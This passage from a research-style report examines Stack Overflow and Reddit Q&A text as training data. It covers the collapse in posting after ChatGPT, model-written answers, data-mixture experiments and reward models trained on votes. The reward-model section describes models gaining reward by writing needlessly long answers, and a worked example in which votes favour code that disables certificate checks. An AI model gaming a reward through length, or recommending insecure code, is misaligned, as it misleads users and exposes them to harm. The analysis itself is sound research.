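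The audits are themselves skewed toward Java, as 26 of the 42 studies that Jallow and Bugiel reviewed covered it. An error rate for Java encryption code may be a poor guide to the error rate for Python answers about dates, where mistakes are easier to see and less dangerous.

### Which country an answer assumes

All of these audits cover programming, so they don't measure error rates for answers about law, school, food or work. Those subjects are harder to check because the right answer often depends on the asker's country, much as the right code depends on the software version. People are just as likely to leave out the country as the version.

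An answer that doesn't name a country can be correct for some readers and wrong for others. For example, an American might write that a boss can dismiss someone without notice. That is usually true in most of the United States, but in Britain an employee who has been in the job for a month is normally entitled to at least a week's notice. On Zhihu, where most people write in Chinese for readers in China, an answer about university admissions can take the Chinese system for granted.

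Smaller assumptions are harder to notice. A tablespoon is about 15 millilitres in an American recipe but 20 in an Australian one. Advice to speak frankly to a manager may suit one workplace and cause offence in another, and there is no official document to check it against.

Some sites record the country separately, as Stack Exchange's law site does with its jurisdiction tags. But a model can't use these tags if the dataset's compilers remove them, as the Pile's did. Without the tag, an answer that says only "your employer has to give you a week's notice" looks like a general rule.

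To find out which countries' rules the answers follow, an audit would take a sample of answers on subjects where the rules differ, record how many name a country, and work out which country's rules the others fit. This would be better than using members' nationalities, which would give only a rough idea because an Indian member may be answering a question about American tax. The audit would also need to separate answers that are wrong everywhere from those that are right in some other country, because adding the missing country would fix only the second kind.

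## Before and after ChatGPT: how the content shifted

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, gave programmers another place to ask questions and gave members of question-and-answer sites a quick way to write answers. Posts from 2024 may therefore differ from posts from 2014 in both the kind of author and the kind of problem. Researchers have treated the release as a natural experiment because it happened on a known day and the sites have detailed records from before and after.

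### Monthly questions

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, gives monthly counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, the searchable public copy of the network's posts.

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow | Relative to November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | 190% |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | 100% |
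| December 2024 | 17,915 | 16% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 3.8% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 1.6% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.9% |

The monthly count of questions had already fallen by 47% between the peak and ChatGPT's release, or about 7% a year on average. After the release, it fell by about 71% a year until September 2026. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been around 82,000 questions that month.

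The earlier decline has several possible causes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to the site's moderation, which drew more criticism from 2018 because newcomers struggled to post questions that stayed open. A site also needs fewer new threads once it covers most common problems, especially if its members close duplicates.

The counts leave out deleted questions, so they depend on when somebody runs the query. In August, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gave the count for July 2026 as 1,442, but by late October it had fallen to 1,175. The count for December 2025 rose from 3,862 in Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* to 4,166, perhaps because the first query ran before the public copy included the whole month. Members and clean-up rules have had years to delete questions from 2014 but only weeks to delete those from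 September 2026, so the real fall is probably steeper than the table shows.

### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The simplest way to estimate ChatGPT's effect is to extend a site's earlier trend past November 2022 and measure how far the actual numbers fall below it. With this design, called an interrupted time series, the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that happened around the same time. Many studies therefore add a comparison group, which makes the design a difference-in-differences. Suppose one site falls from 100 posts a day to 70 while a similar site, whose members can't use ChatGPT, falls from 100 to 90. Without ChatGPT, the first site would presumably have fallen to 90 as well, so the estimated effect is a drop of 22% (from 90 to 70) instead of 30%.

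That reasoning fails if the two sites were already diverging. One way to check is to repeat the calculation using a placebo date, a pretend launch date from before ChatGPT existed. Any effect found at that date must have another cause.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four other sites: its Russian-language version, the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, and Stack Exchange's two mathematics sites. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and the free version was poor at mathematics. The data run from January 2022 to May 2023, just before Stack Exchange's moderators went on strike. In the six months after the release, Stack Overflow's weekly posts (questions and answers together) fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. Before that, the weekly figure had been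 dropping by about 7,000 a year, so the site lost nearly three years' worth in half a year.

Relative to the comparison sites, posts on Stack Overflow were down 15% on average over the six months and about 25% by the end. The standard error of the average implies a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 24%. The estimated drop for questions alone was 10%, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers call 25% a lower bound because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, but that holds only if nothing else was reducing posts on Stack Overflow at the time.

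Survey answers give weak support to the same conclusion. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar people who didn't use it. The survey probably missed many people who had already stopped visiting.

According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' summary, Burtch, Lee and Chen found a drop of about 20% within 15 weeks. They saw no decline in Reddit's developer communities. According to Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025), they suggest that social ties protected those communities.

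Comparison groups are harder to find for later years because, by 2024, people in Russia and China had capable models of their own and models had become much better at mathematics. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, instead compared the number of questions about 30 programming languages with its earlier trend. By November 2025, the number was about 80% below that trend. The raw count for the whole site fell by around 96% over a similar period, but the trend was falling too.

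### Drift between communities on Reddit

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Ibrahim and Zaki used placebo dates to test how far such estimates can be trusted. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where members mostly share projects and photos. To cancel out seasonal changes, they compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the lower end of the 95% interval was a 3.4% fall.

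They then ran the same analysis at 66 placebo dates. For the advice communities, the results averaged close to zero but ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. If these communities had been drifting upwards at the fastest of those rates, the main result could be hiding a fall of about 4% caused by ChatGPT. Even that would be only about half the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn had reported for Reddit advice communities.

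ChatGPT made no detectable difference to the number of posts in six communities for casual curiosity, including r/explainlikeimfive. After its release, their posts fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002), but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years. Comparing only the periods before and after the release can therefore make an existing decline look like an effect of ChatGPT.

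Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift like this could produce any of the published estimates, including those for Stack Overflow. Drift may well help explain why the estimates disagree. Xue and colleagues, for example, put the average decline on Stack Overflow at 2.6% in a conference paper and 14% in the later version. However, the placebo dates measure drift between Reddit communities, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got similar results when they allowed each of their sites its own trend. Drift of 10% or 20% a year can't explain a fall of more than 99% in under four years. It mainly makes ChatGPT's effect in its first six months uncertain.

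For someone compiling training data, the contrast between the two sites matters more than the exact percentages. Reddit's advice communities still get plenty of new questions. Their posts rose 24% relative to those in the hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25, though changes in how Google shows Reddit pages may have contributed.

### Harder questions on rarer subjects

To see which kinds of question had disappeared, Han and colleagues sampled 30 Python questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025, a total of 54,600. A language model labelled each one as basic, intermediate or advanced. The share of basic questions averaged 33.5% before ChatGPT and was 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

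That larger share doesn't mean that people posted more advanced questions. If the whole site had the same mix as the Python sample, the monthly counts would work out roughly as follows:

| | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 109,120 | 4,166 | −96% |
| Basic | 36,600 | 280 | −99% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 2,240 | −86% |

Advanced questions became more prominent because they disappeared more slowly.

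The estimated size of the shift depends on the model's labels. Four trained people labelled 324 questions, and all four agreed on only 124. The researchers tested the model against those 124, which were presumably the clearest cases, so it may be less reliable on the rest. Their other measure, which counts branches and loops in posted code, changed much less. Across 13 languages, the code was about 4.9% more complex than expected from the earlier trend. Both measures suggest that questions got harder, but the evidence for a large change in the mix of questions comes only from the model's labels.

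*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), a study from Graz University of Technology, found a milder change in the first six months. The average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5. The share of medium-difficulty questions rose and the share of easy ones fell, while hard questions showed no clear trend.

Timing could explain part of the disagreement, because the share of advanced questions in Han and colleagues' sample kept climbing for three years. The two studies also define difficulty differently. The Graz researchers trained their classifier on 2,360 practice problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers prepare for job interviews. Hard LeetCode problems usually need a clever algorithm, so the classifier could easily miss what makes a Stack Overflow question hard if it is about, for example, a server that fails only under heavy traffic.

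The subjects also changed. Han and colleagues sorted the Python questions into 50 topics. After ChatGPT's release, the ten topics that had been most common, such as loops and text matching, made up a smaller share of questions, and the ten that had been rarest, such as testing tools and systems for very large datasets, made up a larger share. Topics picked for being unusually popular often become less popular anyway, but the researchers found no similar shift when they repeated the analysis on 2019–2022.

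Basic questions declined most clearly in the subjects with the most existing threads, probably because models trained on those threads could answer such questions well. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that posts declined more for programming languages with more public projects on GitHub. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics cards, may have increased slightly as interest in AI grew.

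According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Sharma and Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while novel questions reached 40.9% of all posts seven months after ChatGPT's release. Many of the novel questions combined technical specialities in new ways, and they weren't necessarily about AI.

This makes recent threads a worse sample of the problems programmers have. A beginner in 2025 who couldn't read a file in Python probably asked a chatbot. The questions that reached Stack Overflow were more often ones that chatbots had failed to answer, or that the asker didn't expect them to answer.

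Recent answers also have fewer votes, though they aren't necessarily worse. In the Graz data, average answer scores fell by about 40% over the two years to May 2023. But the vote totals came from a later data dump, so the newest answers had the least time to collect votes. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted only the votes from each post's first five weeks and found no significant change after ChatGPT. A dataset with a fixed vote threshold, such as the Pile's three upvotes, would still exclude more of the recent answers.

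### Who stopped posting

Studies disagree about whether newcomers or experienced members cut back more. Burtch and colleagues found, in Ghimire and Gupta's summary, that the decline was mostly among newer users with few ties to the site. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many the author had written before, and found the smallest decline among first-time authors:

| Author's earlier posts | Change relative to comparison sites |
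|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1–10 | −22% |
| 11–100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

In this table, people are first-time authors only when they ask their first question, but another study could still class them as newcomers when they ask a second. This may explain some of the disagreement. Quinn and Gutt grouped Stack Exchange members by how active they were. The European's *Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find* reports that questions from casual users fell by 18% and became more complex, while activity among heavier users fell less.

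Established members also left. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), lower-reputation members tended to leave first, but after 2022 high-reputation members left at an accelerating rate and steadily closed the gap.

Ching argues that experts lose interest when a chatbot lets anyone produce an expert-looking answer, but records of who left can't confirm that motive. Experts also had fewer questions to answer and fewer people around to notice their answers, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest is why answers from experienced members fell more sharply. A small group of members had earned most of the reputation and cast most of the votes, so losing some of them could change the newest threads considerably.

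Other members may have changed roles. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) studied people with at least ten posts in the year before ChatGPT. They labelled those whose posts were at least 80% questions "consumers" and those whose posts were at least 80% answers "producers". Over the following year, consumers asked fewer questions and posted more answers, and producers posted fewer answers. The consumers' answers became more similar to those an OpenAI model gave to the same questions. The share of answers that askers accepted fell for consumers and rose for producers.

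Some of the change in roles might have happened without ChatGPT. The study classed members as consumers after a year in which they did little but ask, so many would probably have answered a bit more the next year anyway. It classed members as producers after a busy year of answering, so many of them would probably have answered less. Sorting members in the same way at a placebo date would show how much of the change comes from this selection. The growing similarity to model-written answers is harder to explain without some use of chatbots.

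### Answers that models wrote

Stack Overflow banned answers from ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. According to Liu, the moderators said that these answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52%. Participants in the paper's user study preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the errors in them 39% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but early ChatGPT answers that moderators missed may still be in the archive, some with upvotes.

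Many other Stack Exchange sites announced similar rules. Liu looked for signs of model-written text in 3.8 million answers from 170 of the network's sites, excluding Stack Overflow. The test used 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. For comparison, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about equally common, and the largest rise for any list was about 7%.

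The rise varied widely between sites. The words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT, but no more common on the most edited third. Many of the sites with large increases cover a single product, such as the online-shop software Magento, while the heavily edited ones include Skeptics and Role-playing Games.

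The difference mainly follows how often authors revise their own answers. Editors removing the words can't explain it, because the same pattern appears in answers that nobody edited. Authors who revise often may have had less use for a chatbot, or people on product forums may have been more tolerant of chatbot answers.

Moderators removed some suspicious text. On code-heavy sites, answers that were posted after ChatGPT's release and disappeared between September 2023 and April 2024 contained marker words at nearly twice the rate of those that stayed. Too few answers disappeared to affect the overall result.

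These word counts don't measure how many answers a model wrote. In 2021 and 2022, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the words. A 14% rise would bring that to about 6.4%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. To convert this into a share of model-written answers, one would need to know how often such answers contain the words. If 30% of them do, the implied share is:

0.8 / (30 − 5.6) ≈ 3.3%

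If only 15% of them do, it is:

0.8 / (15 − 5.6) ≈ 8.5%

Both calculations also depend on people's own vocabulary having stayed the same. But people who often read chatbot replies may start using "crucial" more themselves, and people who paste in a model's answer may first delete words typical of chatbots. Liu found that part of the rise came from people who had been posting since before ChatGPT, but couldn't tell whether these people had copied model text, rewritten it or picked up its style.

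Ibrahim and Zaki converted detection software's scores into estimated shares of model-written Reddit posts by having four language models write posts and measuring how the software scored them. They estimated that the share of model-written posts grew by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25. They found no extra growth in the comments, which contain the answers, but the software could reliably recognise comments from only two of the four models. These figures compare two groups of communities, so they don't give the total share of model-written text in either.

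Neither study covers Quora. The rise in marker words varied so much within one network that applying a figure from Stack Exchange or Reddit to Quora would be a guess.

### What each part of the archive represents

Stack Overflow had about 58 million questions and answers in early June 2023 (del Rio-Chanona et al.) and 60.4 million in January 2026 (Han et al.), so only about 4% of the archive comes from those two and a half years.

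Stack Overflow said in October 2026 that its content helps to train models, in reply to reports of this decline. That can be true even if the site gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month, because developers can keep training models on the old threads. But those threads can't cover software released after people stopped posting.

| Years | Monthly questions | What the threads represent | Main problem as training data |
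|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2014 | Rose to a peak of 207,169 | Common programming problems of the time | Much of the software has changed |
| 2015 to November 2022 | Fell to 109,120 | Common problems, increasingly those without an earlier thread | Closed duplicates hide how common a problem was |
| December 2022 to 2024 | Fell to 17,915 | More of the problems that early chatbots couldn't solve | Unknown amount of model-written text |
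| 2025 and 2026 | Fell below 1,000 | Mostly advanced or unusual problems | Too few threads to cover new software |

The boundaries are approximate, and the change after November 2022 was gradual. A dataset that ends that month contains almost no chatbot text but lacks everything posted since. A dataset of only later posts has newer code, but fewer people wrote the posts, and they cover less of what beginners need. Even the full archive has little about the problems beginners have with a library released in 2025, because hardly anyone posted about them.

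## Training experiments: what this text does to a model

Outdated answers and missing subjects in the training data affect a language model's users only if they change what the model produces. The most direct way to test this is to train two models that differ only in their training text and compare their output. Full-size training runs are too expensive to repeat, so researchers mostly use small models, and they usually change several sources of text at once.

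### Predicting Stack Exchange posts

Gao and colleagues trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text. They used a sample of the Pile for one, raw English pages from Common Crawl for another, and CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl, for the third. On Stack Exchange posts kept out of the training text, the Pile model scored 0.815 bits per byte (lower is better), the raw-crawl model 1.129 and the CC-100 model 1.541.

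Bits per byte is a unit from data compression. An uncompressed byte, usually one letter or symbol, takes up 8 bits. A compressor that uses a model's predictions can store a byte in log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that byte. A byte with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 100% takes none. An average of 0.815 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% per byte, and 1.541 bits to about 34%.

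Models predict tokens instead of bytes, so the researchers converted the usual training loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss / ln 2

This allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

At its usual weight, Stack Exchange would supply only about 2 GB of a 40 GB sample of the Pile. The model trained on the Pile still needed 28% fewer bits to encode Stack Exchange text than one trained on raw Common Crawl, although the Pile's GitHub code and technical chat logs probably helped too. The model trained on CC-100 did worst, perhaps because CC-100's filter discards pages that are too similar to Wikipedia or too different from it. Gao and colleagues suspect that this severely limits the variety of the text.

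These scores measure how well a model predicts text from the source, not how useful its answers are. A model improves its score by predicting the "Q:" and "A:" labels, the indentation of code and stock phrases such as "this worked for me", and by predicting wrong answers as much as right ones. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the Pile model scored 50.1% and the CC-100 model 49.7%, so the Pile model's large advantage on Stack Exchange posts hardly carried over to this test.

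A larger model can also do well on a source missing from its training data. The largest GPT-3 model, which OpenAI trained mainly on web pages and books, scored 0.732 on a tenth of the Stack Exchange test posts, better than the score of the much smaller Pile model. However, GPT-3's web pages may have included some Stack Exchange threads.

### Dropping a source or changing its weight

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) studied which sources matter for other tasks. They removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest, and tested it on 27 sets of questions. Removing the group that included Stack Exchange lowered the average score by only 0.1, compared with 4.8 for removing the web crawl.

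This result doesn't isolate the effect of Stack Exchange, which made up only about a quarter of a group that also contained GitHub code and a set of mathematical problems. The average change was small, but it combines larger changes, including a fall of 5.8 on common-sense questions and a rise of 4.4 on questions reworded to be harder. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these changes may be chance. None of the tests required programming.

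Other researchers keep every source and adjust the weights. A method called DoReMi, which Xie, Pham and colleagues introduced in *DoReMi* (2023), does this in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mix.
2. Train a second small model, repeatedly raising the weight of sources where its loss is furthest above the reference model's. A source with losses of 2.6 and 2.0 gains weight over one with losses of 1.1 and 1.0.
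3. Average the weights over that run and use them to train a large model.

On the Pile, this cut Stack Exchange from 9.29% of the text to 1.53%. (The starting figure is higher than the 5.13% of bytes because Xie and colleagues counted tokens.) An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix nevertheless predicted all 22 sources, including Stack Exchange, better than one trained on the old mix. Its average accuracy on five other tests was 6.5 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, and that learning from the sources in between helps a model with the rest.

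DoReMi's weights did less well in a later test with a smaller model. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that a 684-million-parameter model trained on the Pile with these weights had a perplexity of 11.48 on Stack Exchange text, compared with 10.41 with the Pile's original weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Only nine of the 17 sources tested improved. The weights also vary with the size of the small models used to set them. When Xie and colleagues used small models of 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, Stack Exchange's weight was 4.52% instead of 1.53%.

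*Chameleon* also compares four methods on SlimPajama, an open corpus with seven sources. They disagree about Stack Exchange by a factor of nearly 40.

| Method | Stack Exchange share | Perplexity on Stack Exchange text | Average score on 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.3% | 7.99 | 37.9% |
| DoReMi | 10.1% | 8.35 | 38.4% |
| DoGE | 23.0% | 7.39 | 39.4% |
| Chameleon | 14.9% | 7.94 | 39.6% |
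| RegMix | 0.6% | 10.63 | 39.3% |

With RegMix's weights, the model was much worse at predicting Stack Exchange posts, but its average score on 13 tests was almost the same as with DoGE's. The tests cover reading, science and everyday reasoning, so they could easily miss a loss of programming knowledge. One test uses text from a question-and-answer site, and the model must judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. All five models scored between 36% and 40% on it, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

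More recent results also favour web pages. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from the Pile. The hand-set weights gave an average score of 45.75%, and the web crawl alone gave 47.83%. The researchers' own mix scored 48.50%. It was 59% web crawl, 31% Wikipedia and 10% from the other 15 sources. But they chose its weights by how well a small model predicted web-crawl text, which favoured web pages over forum posts.

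It is also risky to choose a weight from small trials. When Yuan and colleagues used small runs to forecast the loss on Stack Exchange text with ten times as much data, the forecast was far off. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes the failure of such experiments to scale to differences in repetition. A small trial can give Stack Exchange a weight of 23% without using any thread twice. In a full pass through the Pile, the same weight would take about nine copies of everything the compilers had:

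0.23 × 1,254 GiB / 32.2 GiB ≈ 9

A source's mixture weight is therefore a poor measure of its influence. These studies suggest that general-purpose models can be trained without most of this text and still pass general tests. The studies don't measure whether a model recommends outdated code, assumes American law or answers beginners curtly.

### Models trained on Stack Overflow

A few projects have instead trained models mostly or entirely on this text. In *Skill over Scale*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2023) trained two models called SOBert on 15 million Stack Overflow answers and their 39.5 million comments, keeping only answers with at least one upvote and one comment. Training on rented hardware would cost about $374 for the smaller model, which has 125 million parameters, and about $1,600 for the larger, which has 762 million.

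SOBert models fill in missing words and sort text into categories, so they can't write answers. In one test, they sorted 60,000 questions into three groups: good questions, poor questions that members had edited, and poor questions that members had closed. The larger model had an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and misses lower the score. BERTBase, a similar general-purpose model, scored 0.82. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 0.47, but the researchers gave it only instructions, while they trained the other models on labelled examples.

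The labels came from members' edits, votes and closures. A high score therefore means the model could predict how members would treat a question, including any unfairness in that treatment. This is useful for moderating Stack Overflow, but it is weak evidence of whether the text helps a model write good code.

BERTOverflow, an earlier model, was trained on 152 million sentences from Stack Overflow but scored only 0.72 on the same test, below the general-purpose model. Its training examples were single sentences, while SOBert's were whole answers with their code and comments. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn think this context mattered because an explanation and the code it describes are often in different sentences. The two projects differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much the comments helped.

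Stack Overflow also publishes results in its advertising for a service that sells access to its data. In an internal test, fine-tuning on the site's content raised the share of "perfect" answers from 14.13% to 31.52% for MPT 30B and from 37.38% to 55.30% for Code Llama 34B, two older open models. Some of the 1,000 test questions came from Stack Exchange, so the fine-tuned models had been trained on similar questions and on the kind of answer its members like.

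The company also cites results for InCoder, a code-writing model. Adding Stack Overflow data raised its score from 5% to 9% on HumanEval and from 6.1% to 9.8% on MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. These results are more informative because software runs each program to check that it works. HumanEval has only 164 problems, though, so the model solved only about seven more. Stack Overflow text also made up an unusually large share of InCoder's training data. *MultiPL-E* (2022) reports that the data included 57 GB from Stack Overflow and 159 GB of code. Current models already score far higher and train on much more code, so the same text may improve them little.

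### Learning from votes

The sites' votes influence a model more directly when they are used as preference data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* first trained a reward model on pairs labelled by its logarithmic rule, then on a smaller number of comparisons that people had made for the purpose.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit comments, includes a pair of comments only if the one with more votes is also the newer one. This guards against the advantage older comments get from having more time to collect votes.

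In 2023, the AI company Hugging Face used Stack Exchange data for every stage of fine-tuning StackLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model learned first from example answers, then from a reward model trained on votes. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn describe a version that used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

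A reward model in training scores both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section turns the difference into a probability p that the label is right. The model is then adjusted to reduce −ln(p). The gradient on each score is proportional in size to 1 − p, so a pair has the most effect when the model gives its label a low probability. This helps when the label is right, but it means a wrong label has the most effect when the model had scored the better answer well above the other.

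Length is an easy pattern for a reward model to pick up. Suppose a reward model could see only which of two answers was longer, and the longer one won 63% of its training pairs, the rate that Amendola and colleagues found for accepted answers. The best fit would give the longer answer a lead of

ln(0.63 / 0.37) ≈ 0.53

That lead is modest for any one pair, but a language model trained to earn high scores can gain it on every question by writing more, even when the extra words add nothing.

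In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of preference data, one of them from Stack Exchange votes, and then trained language models against those reward models. They found that most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over models that had only learned from examples. However, they measured that improvement partly with another language model as the judge, and such judges often favour long answers too.

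Reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes score high on RewardBench, so they must be learning more than answer length. Developers can check how much more by comparing answers of similar length or by subtracting the predicted effect of length from the score.

Popularity can also be a poor way to choose training examples. *SantaCoder* (2023) tested selecting code by its project's GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. The share of Java problems solved on the first try fell from 10% to 8%, and the share of JavaScript problems fell from 12% to 8%. Stars differ from votes on answers, and selecting by stars leaves less code to train on. Still, the result is a reason to test a vote threshold before assuming it helps.

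### A pair that teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose that in 2015, a programmer asks why their program can't connect to their company's server. Ten minutes later, someone posts a 400-word answer with code that turns off the check on the server's identity. The error disappears, and the asker accepts the answer. In 2018, another member explains in 60 words how to make the program trust the company's certificate, which fixes the connection and keeps the check. A researcher downloads the thread in 2020.

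| | Early answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 words | 60 words |
| Net votes | 30 | 14 |
| Years on the page | 5 | 2 |
| Votes per year | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted | Yes | No |
| Score under the logarithmic rule | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 |

The logarithmic rule and the simpler comparison of net votes in *WorldPM* both label the unsafe answer as better. Yet the later answer collected votes faster, even though it was lower on the page. The Stanford dataset's timing rule would exclude this pair because the older answer has more votes. It would also exclude many pairs in which the older answer really was better.

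If the label wrongly prefers the unsafe answer, a reward model that has already learned to score the safe answer 1.5 and the unsafe one 1.0 gives that label a probability of 38%. Training therefore pushes the scores in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.62. If the scores were reversed, the strength would be only 0.38.

The pair doesn't include a reason for the label, so the model could learn that explanations help, that long answers are better or that switching off security checks is good advice. One such pair among 15 million would hardly matter. But if many pairs favour insecure code, the reward model can learn that preference, and a language model trained with it may recommend such code to people who have never visited Stack Overflow. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues found that insecure answers had higher average scores, although they compared answers across threads.

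### What later training changes

Developers now often follow the first stage of pretraining with more specialised text, some of it written by other models. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, used up to six data mixes in sequence. Web pages made up 70–80% of the early mixes. Later mixes contained more instructions, selected educational text and synthetic text, and instruction data made up 20% of the final 100 billion tokens. Forum threads from the web crawl would therefore have had most of their weight early in training.

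Synthetic text reduces the share of training data written by forum members, but it doesn't necessarily remove their influence. If a model learned an old date-parsing method from Stack Overflow and then writes 1,000 Python lessons, many of them may contain that method. The lessons would have no usernames, votes or post dates to show where it came from.

Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as programs with automatic tests. This should correct some skews better than others. Code that calls a removed function will fail if the tests use the current version of the library, so the model learns to avoid that function. The hand-written date code may pass every test, and so may code that connects to a server without checking the server's identity, unless a test tries to intercept the connection. Tests of code also don't train a model to change its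 tone or to say which country's employment law it has assumed.

Longpre and colleagues offer some evidence that pretraining has lasting effects. They pretrained models on web pages collected in different years, then fine-tuned them for tasks such as classifying news articles. Models did worse when the pretraining text and the test came from different years, and substantial fine-tuning didn't remove the gap. The effect was stronger in the 1.5-billion-parameter model than in the 20-million-parameter model.

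That study predates the long reinforcement learning runs developers use now, so it can't show how much of an earlier skew remains after them. To find out, researchers could train two models, one with Stack Exchange text and one without it, and give both the same later training. They would need to compare the models before and after that later training, using questions about security, tone and unusual subjects as well as standard benchmarks.

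### Changing only the authors

None of these experiments changes who wrote the posts while keeping the subject and quality the same. Removing Stack Exchange from the training data removes not only its authors' writing but also programming questions, code and the question-and-answer format. A model might then behave differently for reasons other than the authors' gender or country.

A better experiment would start with threads that have two good answers, one by a woman and one by a man. The women's answers would form one training set and the men's the other. The researchers would match the answers for length, age and correctness, then fine-tune a copy of the same model on each set. They would repeat this several times with different random starting points, since even two runs on identical text differ a little. People who didn't know which model was which would then compare the replies for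 accuracy, tone, choice of tools and assumptions about the reader.

The 24,496 threads in the smaller set from Amendola and colleagues would be a natural place to start. With answers averaging about 950 characters, each training set would have at most 23 million characters, which is tiny for pretraining but enough for fine-tuning. Mistakes in the gender labels would hide part of any effect. If 80% of the answers labelled as women's were by women, and 1–10% of those labelled as men's were too, the share of answers by women would differ between the sets by only 70 to 79 percentage points instead of 100.

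The same design would work for comparing countries, using the locations in members' profiles. Programming may be the wrong subject for that version, because questions about workplace disputes or cooking would give authors more room to differ. But with those subjects it would be harder to judge whether two answers are equally good.

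## Tests of trained models: which skews show

Only a developer can retrain a commercial model without its forum text. Everyone else has to test the finished model for skews that also appear in the posts, and a match alone can't show where a skew came from. Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so each score needs a date.

### Common and rare programming languages

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) compares how four models performed on the same tasks in nine programming languages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, all released in 2024 or 2025. On average, the share of programs that passed every automatic test was 79% in Python and Java, 62% in five less common languages, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are too new to appear much in the models' training text.

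The table gives OpenAI's results for the hardest of the three sets of tasks.

| Language | Public GitHub projects | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
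| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Popularity explains only part of this. Java has about 120 times as many projects as Haskell, yet o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell. Lua has about half as many projects as R, but the models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because Lua is more like Python. *CangjieBench* (2026) points out that Lua and R have long histories and still appear in modern training text. Past a certain amount, more training text may barely improve results on short tasks like these.

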